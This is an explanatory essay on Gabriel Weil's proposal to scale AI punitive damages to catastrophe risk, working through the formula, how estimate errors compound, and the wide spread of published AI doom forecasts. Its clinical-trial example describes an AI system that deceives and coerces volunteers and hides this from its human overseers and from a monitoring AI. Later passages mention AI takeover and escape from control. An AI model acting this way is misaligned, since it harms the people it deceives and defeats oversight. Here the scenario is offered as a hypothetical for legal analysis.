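# How Uncertain Probabilities Affect Punitive Damages Scaled to AI Catastrophe Risk

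## How an award scaled to catastrophe risk is calculated

Punitive damages are money that a defendant must pay beyond the victim's loss, to punish or to deter. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using them for advanced AI systems, which may carry a small chance of a disaster so large that nobody could ever collect compensation for it. If a system does limited harm in an incident that could have become the disaster (a near-miss), the court would add a catastrophe-scaled award to the victims' compensation, equal to the probability of the disaster times its cost.

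Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the cost of a catastrophe is also open to dispute. An error in either number carries directly into the award. How courts handle these uncertain numbers affects how careful AI companies will be and whether anyone can predict what they will owe. The subject has recently become more relevant to politics, with the Trump administration embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

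### Torts, damages and juries

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Torts include car accidents, assaults, defective products and medical malpractice, and would include many of the injuries an AI system might cause to a stranger. The injured person, the plaintiff, sues for money, usually compensatory damages, which make up for the victim's loss or, as *Perspectives on the Future of Tort Damages* puts it, return the victim to the "rightful position". Open Casebook's *Damages* divides compensatory damages into those for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost income, and those for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering.

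In most cases the plaintiff must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For activities that are uncommon and dangerous even when done with reasonable care, courts apply strict liability, and the defendant is liable however careful it was. Weil gives blasting with dynamite as one example in *Your AI Breaks It?* and would treat training and deploying advanced AI the same way.

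Economists care about damages mainly because the prospect of paying them affects what a company does before anyone is injured. A company that expects to pay for every injury its product causes has a reason to prevent each injury that costs less to prevent than to compensate. Without liability, those injuries are an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and so isn't included in the price.

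Judges decide questions of law and juries decide questions of fact. Weil explained how this applies to punitive damages in an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The judge decides whether a plaintiff can claim them. The jury decides the amount, within limits that the judge enforces, and the judge can overturn the jury's finding if no reasonable jury could have reached it. So a jury of laypeople would decide the probability of an AI catastrophe, after hearing the plaintiffs' expert argue for one figure and the company's expert for another.

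### Why nobody can collect after an uninsurable harm

Compensatory damages deter only if somebody can pay them. Human extinction would leave no plaintiff and no court, and a catastrophe well short of extinction could still leave the legal system unable to function. Even if the courts survived, the company responsible could run out of money. In Weil's example, a million deaths would bankrupt the company and leave most of the damages unpaid. An uninsurable harm is one so large that no firm or insurer could pay the damages, or no working court would be left to award them.

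The threshold above which a harm counts as uninsurable is unsettled. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, although Weil's paper had set the threshold at $1 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as an amount that insurers could feasibly cover in full or for the most part. Weil would start with a low threshold and let companies raise it by buying more insurance. A firm with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary compensatory damages for harms up to $100 billion, and only the risk of larger harms would count toward punitive damages.

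A company is judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay an award in full, and liability beyond what it can pay does not deter it further. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets. The developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Society's expected loss is $10 billion from the first release and $50 billion from the second. The developer's expected loss is 1% of its assets either way, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release.

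Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should keep to a negligence standard, because a firm still gains something from taking care if doing so might let it escape liability. Weil instead concludes that the firm should pay for the risk before the catastrophe, while it still can.

### The clinical trial

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives a worked example. A company puts an AI system in charge of testing a hazardous new medicine on volunteers. Too few people sign up when told the truth, so the system deceives and coerces others into joining. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

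The system was not doing what its operators wanted. Its failure was limited, perhaps because it had narrow goals or a short time horizon, but the people who deployed it could not have been confident in advance that it would be. A system with the same defect but more ambitious goals might have kept up the deception until it could do far more damage.

Suppose 100 plaintiffs each suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. If this amount is awarded as punitive damages and split equally, each plaintiff receives $20 million on top of the $100,000 in compensation. The punitive total is 200 times the compensatory total, and, citing due process, American courts have been reluctant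 to allow such large multiples.

### The formula

Equal shares are fair enough when every victim has the same injury from the same cause. For other cases Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, offers a general rule:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages that go to one plaintiff.
- N is the total uninsurable harm to expect from the defendant's conduct, $2 billion in the example.
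- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to expect from the defendant's conduct, so that CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury.
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

Elasticity here measures how much the precautions that would have protected the plaintiff would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, relative to the reduction in the plaintiff's expected injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophe risk, the elasticity is 1. If they halve the injury but cut the catastrophe risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Weil includes the term because a company could otherwise learn to suppress small, embarrassing incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

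N is a sum over the different ways in which a catastrophe might come about. For each pathway, Weil would have evaluators estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, and then the chance that a capable system would take it. Multiplying the two gives the pathway's probability, p, and multiplying that by the size of the harm, M, gives its expected cost:

N = p₁M₁ + p₂M₂ + p₃M₃ + …

The total is a lower bound, because evaluators will not think of every pathway.

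The least likely pathway can easily make up most of the sum. In the interview with Filan, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. Filan put the value of a statistical life, the dollar figure agencies use for preventing one expected death, at roughly $10 million. Agencies infer this figure from what people pay to reduce small risks. At that value, and counting only the eight billion people now alive, the million-death pathway adds $1 billion to N and the extinction pathway adds $80 billion, so almost the whole award depends on the one-in-a-million estimate.

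N is the harm that a reasonable person would have expected at the time of training or deployment, given the information that the defendant had or should have had. Weil grants that there may be no uniquely correct value, and would let the jury pick an estimate within the range that a reasonable person should have arrived at.

### How errors in the inputs reach the award

Each term in N is a probability times a cost, so the award is proportional to both. If the clinical trial's probability were 2% instead of 0.2%, the total would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, or $200 million per patient. If it were 0.02%, the total would fall to $200 million, or $2 million per patient. The patients' injuries are $10 million in all three cases.

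When both inputs are wrong, the errors multiply. If the jury's probability is *a* times the true one and its cost is *b* times the true one, the award is *ab* times what it should be. Two tenfold errors in the same direction make a hundredfold error. In opposite directions they cancel, which is some comfort, though no court could know that it had been so lucky. For the clinical trial the totals look like this:

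| Probability of catastrophe | Cost of $100 billion | Cost of $1 trillion | Cost of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 0.2% | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 2% | $2 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |

If the company's expert argues for the figures behind the top left cell and the plaintiffs' expert for those behind the bottom right, the resulting awards are $20 million and $200 billion. These differ by a factor of ten thousand, even though neither expert is more than a factor of ten from Weil's numbers on either input. The larger award is about ten times what insurers could feasibly cover, so a company might be judgment-proof against an award meant to avoid that problem.

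Uncertainty about the probability alone can change the award as much. For example, if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and its probability is anywhere between one in a million and one in ten, the award ranges from $1 million, a tenth of the patients' compensation, to $100 billion. This example spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each factor of ten is equally likely.

The elasticity terms, by contrast, only divide N among the plaintiffs. In Weil's example all the injuries are alike, so EP equals EA and the ratio is 1. Suppose instead that the system's deception injured fifty of the patients and an ordinary dosing mistake injured the other fifty, with elasticities of 1 for the deceived and 0.2 for the misdosed. The average is 0.6, so each deceived patient receives $20 million × 1/0.6, about $33.3 million, and each misdosed patient receives $20 million × 0.2/0.6,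 about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion. (In general, the shares add up to N only if the average weights each injury by its compensatory damages.) If the jury had put the lower elasticity at 0.4, the awards would have been about $28.6 million and $11.4 million, and the company would still have owed $2 billion.

That holds within a single trial. But if the misdosed patients sue in another state, where the jury regards their injury as typical and sets the ratio at 1, they collect $20 million each. The company then pays about $2.67 billion in all, a third more than N. Such errors are fairly likely because nobody observes this kind of elasticity directly. It describes how two different risks would have changed under precautions the company did not take.

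CT raises a subtler problem. Weil wants companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, so the formula defines CT as *expected* compensable harm. But Weil then estimates CT by working out how much harm the system has *actually* done, and dividing the $2 billion among the actual victims fits that approach. The difference matters whenever the near-miss was not certain to happen. Suppose that at deployment there was a one in ten chance of a scandal like the clinical trial, and no other compensable harm was possible. If CT is the actual harm, the company owes $2 billion if the scandal occurs and nothing if it does not, so it expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. If CT is the expected harm, it is only $1 million, so the total award is $20 billion and the company expects to pay the full $2 billion.

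Expected harm is thus the better choice for deterrence, but it requires the jury to estimate one more probability, which it could get wrong. If the chance of the scandal had been 1%, the award would have been $200 billion. Weil accepts that the scheme works poorly when developers think near-misses are unlikely.

### Where the proposal stands

No court has adopted the formula. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, acknowledged that there was no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, called the idea unprecedented and said it would require a major shift in doctrine across all of tort law. Current law also reserves punitive damages for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. Weil believes that state courts have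 the power to change both rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so. A statute would also let companies know in advance what damages they could face, whereas courts can only decide cases as they arise.

The law on AI is young. Ramakrishnan observes that American courts have only in the last few years begun to hear the first major batch of tort suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents. In February 2026, Weil was still presenting punitive damages for uninsurable risks in a talk that Harvard Law School listed as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. That October, Weil (2026) was still calling for legal changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

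If a court or legislature adopted the formula, it would have to decide what to use for the probability. Weil thinks juries should use the best available estimate and accept some error, which does little harm as long as it favours neither side. Others would count doubts about the figure against the company that created the risk. A stricter view is that courts should award only what the plaintiffs have firmly proved. A fourth position, from decision theory, is that nobody can justify a single probability here, so courts should follow rules made for unknown probabilities. The last is that courts should not put a number on the risk at all.

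## How far apart published estimates of AI catastrophe are

A court's choice among these positions matters mainly because forecasters disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by enough to make the same award trivial or ruinous.

### Estimates from 2026

In May and June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% in the slow scenario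 and 1% in the rapid one.

People who work on preventing such catastrophes give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to attend such a summit, so the group leans towards high estimates. The question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI.

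Two AI researchers gave their own estimates that autumn. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Paul Christiano, who helped invent training chatbots on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that an AI takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions.

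Other prominent people's views are just as far apart. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number but considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the probability of AI doom at 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

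### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find out whether argument could narrow such disagreements. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as Hadshar describes it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent June to October 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. (Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.) The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards both for accuracy and for persuading others. Their median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction were:

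| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two medians differ by a factor of 200 for 2030 and by a factor of about 8 for 2100. Individuals differed far more than the groups. Seven participants put the probability of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, almost 400,000 times as high. The experts disagreed even more about the next few years, with answers ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, as the blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

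In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were seeking confirmation of their existing beliefs on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

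In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. The large gap is unsurprising because the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, but each side in a trial would also choose an expert whose estimate helped its case. The jury would then have only days to settle a disagreement that these participants could not settle in eight weeks.

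A jury might hope to settle the disagreement by checking whose past forecasts came true. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

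That is little reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The typical individual did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. People's accuracy also did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk. A judge could not tell from these track records whether the witness who gives 0.1% or the one who gives 20% is closer to the truth.

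Faster progress alone would not bring the two sides together either. The 2026 panel's median for 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid, so anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress has reason to raise it. But the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project already put a 90% probability on AI outperforming humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed with the concerned group about what would follow. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

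### What the estimates disagree about

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people were answering different questions. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study of 272 experts, found that they gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The other panel gave 0.08% to 1% by 2030. But in the MIT study, an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The other panel's threshold was the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

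The estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel depend heavily on how the event is defined. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by the same date, the medians were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. The probability of an ordinary AI disaster, which insurers and courts could perhaps handle, is therefore much less disputed than the probability of the catastrophe that would determine the punitive damages.

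Takeover is another distinct outcome. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition, under which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them are powerless to do so. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but the definition does not require it. If a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, a 10% chance of takeover would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction from takeover. A court would also have to decide whether a takeover in which nobody died was an uninsurable harm and, if so, what it would cost.

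Estimates also depend on the period they cover. EconoTimes, in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), reports that Christiano put the risk over three years at close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. This is compatible with about 10% over one year, because the two estimates cover different periods and make different assumptions about precautions. Over very long periods, even the opposing camps can give similar estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

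A court could eliminate these differences by asking every expert the same precisely worded question. The wording would need care, since the public's median estimate for AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed how they asked. The tournament suggests that much disagreement would remain, since its participants disagreed even though they all had the same definition and deadlines.

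Each expert is also uncertain, so a jury would still face uncertainty even if it knew which expert to believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the panel's earlier forecasts and found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation, and uncertainty within each expert's own answers for the other half. Those forecasts covered many subjects besides catastrophe, so the split may be different here. An expert can also be uncertain about a single probability. Suppose she accepts the panel's figures of 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall probability is 6%, and it will move to 2% or 10% when she learns which kind of progress is under way.

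### From all AI to one company's decision

To apply Weil's formula, a court would need the risk that one developer created by training or deploying one system, as a reasonable developer would have judged it at the time. None of these figures is an estimate of that risk, because the forecasters were considering every AI system that anyone might build over years or decades.

Hubinger put the risk of extinction in the next ten years above 10%, but described current risks as low in the same statement, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Someone injured by a model already on the market could not fairly ask a jury to use the higher figure, and the company's lawyers could cite Hubinger's view of current risks in response. Christiano's 10% also seems to depend largely on systems that do not exist yet. Christiano gives about a one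 in three chance that, unless developers slow down, superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) will arrive within a year.

A court could try to estimate the risk from a single release by dividing up the global figure. The median expert's estimate is 1% by 2030 under rapid progress, or 0.2% a year if the risk is the same every year for about five years. If the defendant's system was in use for one year, five developers contributed equally to that year's risk, and each released ten equally risky systems, the defendant's release accounts for a fiftieth of 0.2%, or 0.004%. For a $1 trillion harm, the award would be $40 million.

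Each of those suppositions is open to attack. The plaintiffs could argue that nearly all the danger comes from the most capable system, which happens to be the defendant's. In that case the whole 0.2% belongs to one release, and the award is $2 billion. The table repeats the calculation for two other starting points:

| Starting estimate | Risk per year from all AI | Award if the release carries a fiftieth of it | Award if the release carries all of it |
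|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress: 0.08% by 2030 | 0.016% | $3.2 million | $160 million |
| Median expert, rapid progress: 1% by 2030 | 0.2% | $40 million | $2 billion |
| Christiano: about 10% in the next year | 10% | $2 billion | $100 billion |

The numbers of developers and releases are invented. The table also keeps the cost at $1 trillion to isolate the effect of the probability, though valuing the deaths in the panel's question at $10 million per life would make the cost thousands of times higher. Even with the cost fixed, the largest award is about 31,000 times the smallest. Moving between rows changes the award by a factor of up to 625, and moving between columns by a factor of 50, so the conversion adds a good deal to the existing uncertainty.

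Dividing the risk into shares may not make sense. Suppose five developers are racing to build the same dangerous system, and any of them would build it if the others stopped. Each can argue that the risk would have been almost the same without its own decision. If courts accept this, nobody pays for a risk that the five created together. Now suppose the catastrophe needs a contribution from all five. Any one of them could have prevented it by stopping, so each decision arguably created the entire risk. Courts that charged each developer on that basis would collect five times the expected harm. The global forecasts don't show which of these situations is closer to the truth.

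The published estimates also combine different paths to catastrophe. Scribner describes two broad ones, in which people either use powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. A jury would have to decide how much the defendant's release had contributed to each.

The forecasts are also difficult to use because they already account for society's response. Some members of the 2026 panel doubted that a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold because they expected earlier accidents to prompt protective rules. Punitive damages after a near-miss are one such response. If a court relied on one of these low forecasts to justify a low award, it would weaken the response the forecaster was counting on.

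What the developer should have known is also open to dispute. A company that released a system in 2023 could point out that the tournament's superforecasters had recently put extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and that hardly anyone had foreseen how fast AI would improve. But the company would have had information the forecasters lacked, such as its own safety tests and its plans for the system. Weil's formula accounts for this by using evaluators' estimates for the particular system. In that respect, the risk from one system may be easier to estimate than the risk from all AI over the next 75 years, because evaluators can test a system that already exists.

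The global figures could still serve as a check. If juries applied the clinical trial's 0.2% to each of 50 releases in a year, and the risks were independent, the combined chance of catastrophe that year would be 9.5%. This is close to Christiano's estimate and nearly 50 times the yearly rate implied by the median expert under rapid progress. Companies could reasonably complain that the awards were based on far more danger than most experts see. The plaintiffs could reply that systems with near-misses are unusually dangerous, and that nobody had applied 0.2% to the other releases.

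### The illustrative range

A court that gave weight to all these estimates could only narrow the probability to a range spanning several orders of magnitude. The illustrative range is a simple model of that position. It uses the earlier example of a $1 trillion harm with a probability between one in a million and one in ten, which gives an award between $1 million and $100 billion. The lower end matches the superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction by 2030. The upper end matches Christiano's figure for the next year, if all the risk is attributed to one system. Neither end is a hard limit. For example, a probability one-fiftieth of the superforecasters' figure would give an award of $20,000.

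Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale is a simplification. As titotal observes, multiplying several quantities with independent errors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An even spread gives the extremes more weight, which suits a case where the experts' estimates do not cluster around any value.

Half of the range lies below a probability of about 1 in 3,200, which would give an award of $316 million. The average probability is much higher, at 0.87%, and would give an award of $8.7 billion. About nine-tenths of that average comes from probabilities between 1% and 10%.

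## The view that courts should use the best estimate and accept the noise

Weil knows that experts disagree this widely about AI risk but thinks courts can still use their estimates, because liability deters through the award a company expects. A company does not know in advance which jury it will get, so the chance of an excessive award can offset the chance of an inadequate one. Weil told Filan it is enough that juries do not systematically err high or low and are "very roughly noisily coming up with a number that tracks the risk". If a statute announced the rule in advance, the expectation of such an award might alone make companies so careful that no jury ever had to make one.

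### Weil's case for rough estimates

Juries regularly hear experts and settle on an amount for pain and suffering, which has no market price. Weil expects them to do the same after hearing opposing experts in an AI case. The jury's question is also narrower than the one forecasters disagree about, because it concerns a single system. How that system failed gives some evidence about what its developer knew.

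Weil also argues that regulation, subsidies and philanthropy depend on an estimate of the risk too, because without one nobody can tell whether a precaution is worth its cost. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, which puts it in what Weil calls a "poorer epistemic position". It must also work out which precautions are effective, whereas liability leaves that to the companies. On this view, ignorance about AI risk is a reason to prefer liability to detailed rules.

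A regulator can often make the right decision without a precise estimate, so the comparison is less favourable to juries than it looks. Suppose a $10 million safety test would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.02%, the test prevents $20 million of expected harm, and if it is 2%, the test prevents $2 billion. The regulator should require the test in both cases, but punitive damages scaled to the risk would differ by a factor of 100.

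Filan asked whether a more mechanical rule would make awards easier to predict. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a fixed formula that would increase damages based on how many items an incident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thought the formula was arbitrary and doubted it would limit juries much, since many of the items are matters of degree. Weil would welcome a legislature adopting a formula whose inputs juries could easily estimate, but did not think anyone had one yet.

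### Trout's objections

Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, thinks courts would do this badly. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout predicts that their estimates would be ad hoc and highly variable and would miss available information. A jury hears the witnesses whom two parties have paid to appear, while engineers at other developers may know more and have no part in the trial. (Trout would have the government survey such people and charge developers a fee based on their answers.)

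Trout also doubts that companies would become more careful, because the awards send a "very oblique and noisy signal". A company that owes $2 billion over a clinical trial does not learn which change to its system would have reduced the award, and it may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. This is plausible, because persuading the jury to accept a probability of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would save the company $1.8 billion, while a tenfold reduction in the actual risk would save that much only if the jury could detect it.

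Weil argues that the variability leaves the expected award unchanged because errors occur in both directions, although economists disagree about how harmless random error is. Filan suggested that ten cases would even out the differences between juries better than one, and Weil agreed that a few would help.

The complaint about the signal is harder to answer. Suppose one developer's release carries a 0.1% risk and another's carries 0.3%, but juries cannot tell them apart and award $2 billion against each. The awards are correct on average, but the safer developer pays $1 billion too much, the other pays $1 billion too little, and neither would save anything by reducing its risk. Weil's argument works only if the jury's figure falls when a company makes its system safer. That depends mostly on how good the evaluations of individual systems are.

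The errors must also balance in dollars, and they don't if juries are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor. Suppose the true probability is 0.2%, the correct award is $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The awards are then $20 billion and $200 million, and their average is $10.1 billion, about five times the correct amount.

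### Whether insurers would estimate the risk better

Weil concedes that liability alone may not worry a developer whose leaders dismiss the risk. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* therefore proposes requiring developers to carry insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release the system only after persuading an insurer to write a policy it could afford, or its investors to put up enough capital instead. This brings in what Weil calls "a more cautious decision-maker", which loses money if it underestimates the risk.

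But insurers need estimates too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists an assessable probability and severity among the standard conditions for insuring a risk. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) replies that an insurer needs only a price it is willing to commit to, and can charge more where the risk is unclear. Insurers covered satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down.

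The nuclear example is weaker than it appears, because insurers refused to cover the first power plants until the government intervened, as Trout recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout's wider review of past catastrophes finds that insurers have a mixed record. They were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. They have priced risks fairly well once they had thought of them, including nuclear accidents, and they have now thought of an AI catastrophe.

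Insurers may still not want to cover the risk. After talking with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for premiums of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million unless the government steps in, and the clinical trial award is four times that amount. Trout also accepts that premiums would depend largely on crude indicators such as the size of the developer's operations. A company might then do less to lower its premium, but it would not pay less for doing the same things more safely.

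The most serious limit is that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer as well. Weil therefore expects extreme, improbable risks to have little effect on premiums, and still wants punitive damages for near-misses. If policies covered those damages, insurers would have a reason to care about catastrophe, but they would be predicting how juries would estimate the risk. Juries would still have to make that estimate, though insurance could make a sceptical developer take it seriously. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, which could at least give juries a figure from someone other than the parties' witnesses.

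### Two best estimates from the same range

Even an unbiased jury has to reduce a spread of probabilities to one number. On the illustrative range, using the mean gives an award about 27 times as large as using the median.

The median is halfway on a logarithmic scale between the ends of the range, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹. That is 10⁻³·⁵, or about 0.032%, which gives the award of $316 million.

One can find the mean by dividing the range into five bands, each spanning a factor of ten and each with a 20% chance of containing the true probability. The average probability within each band is about 3.9 times the band's lower end.

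| Probability | Average award in this band | Contribution to the mean (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $3.9 million | $0.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $39 million | $8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $391 million | $78 million |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $3.9 billion | $782 million |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $39 billion | $7.8 billion |

The contributions add up to $8.7 billion. Calculus gives the same answer. For a range from *a* to *b* spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the mean is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). Here that is 0.1/11.5, or 0.87%.

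The mean and median awards respond differently to evidence. If the company proved that the probability could not exceed 1%, the mean award would fall from $8.7 billion to $1.1 billion and the median award from $316 million to $100 million. If it proved instead that the probability might be as low as one in a billion, the median award would fall to $10 million, but the mean award would still be $5.4 billion. If courts used the mean, the parties would therefore argue mostly about the highest credible estimate.

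### Combining the witnesses' figures

A jury starts with a few numbers from witnesses rather than a neat range, and it can combine them in several ways. Suppose the company's expert says 0.02% and the plaintiffs' expert says 2%. The ordinary average is 1.01%, which gives an award of $10.1 billion.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. With two experts, this means multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. Here that gives a probability of about 0.2% and an award of $2 billion.

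The main argument for this method is its record. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it typically beats the ordinary average on real-world data, perhaps because it is more sensitive to differences between low probabilities. An expert who says one in a million may know something that nearly rules the event out, yet the ordinary average is almost the same whether that expert says one in a million or one in a thousand. The method also did better in a simulation in which experts watched the same evidence and each stopped at a random moment. Those who watched longer tended to give more extreme forecasts, so it made sense to give those forecasts more weight.

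That simulation was a reply to a blog post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which defends the ordinary average. The post argues that averaging is right when one expert is roughly correct, the others add nothing, and there is no way to tell which expert is correct. A jury hearing two confident experts it doesn't know is often in that position.

The post also shows that the geometric method can give inconsistent answers, which is a particular problem for Weil's formula because it adds up separate pathways. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance that people will use the system as a weapon to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a 0.01% chance that the system will cause one by escaping control. The other expert reverses the two figures. They agree that the total is 1.01%, which implies an award of $10.1 billion. But if the jury takes the geometric mean for each pathway and then adds, it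 gets about 0.1% twice, and the award drops to $2 billion only because the risk was divided into pathways. Ordinary averages give $10.1 billion whether the jury averages the totals or each pathway separately.

Ordinary averaging can also be badly misleading. One reader of the post imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. Another reader replied with a case where the outlier is right. Nine people guess that they are very unlikely to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, while the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. A jury cannot tell from the estimates alone whether an outlier is mistaken or better informed.

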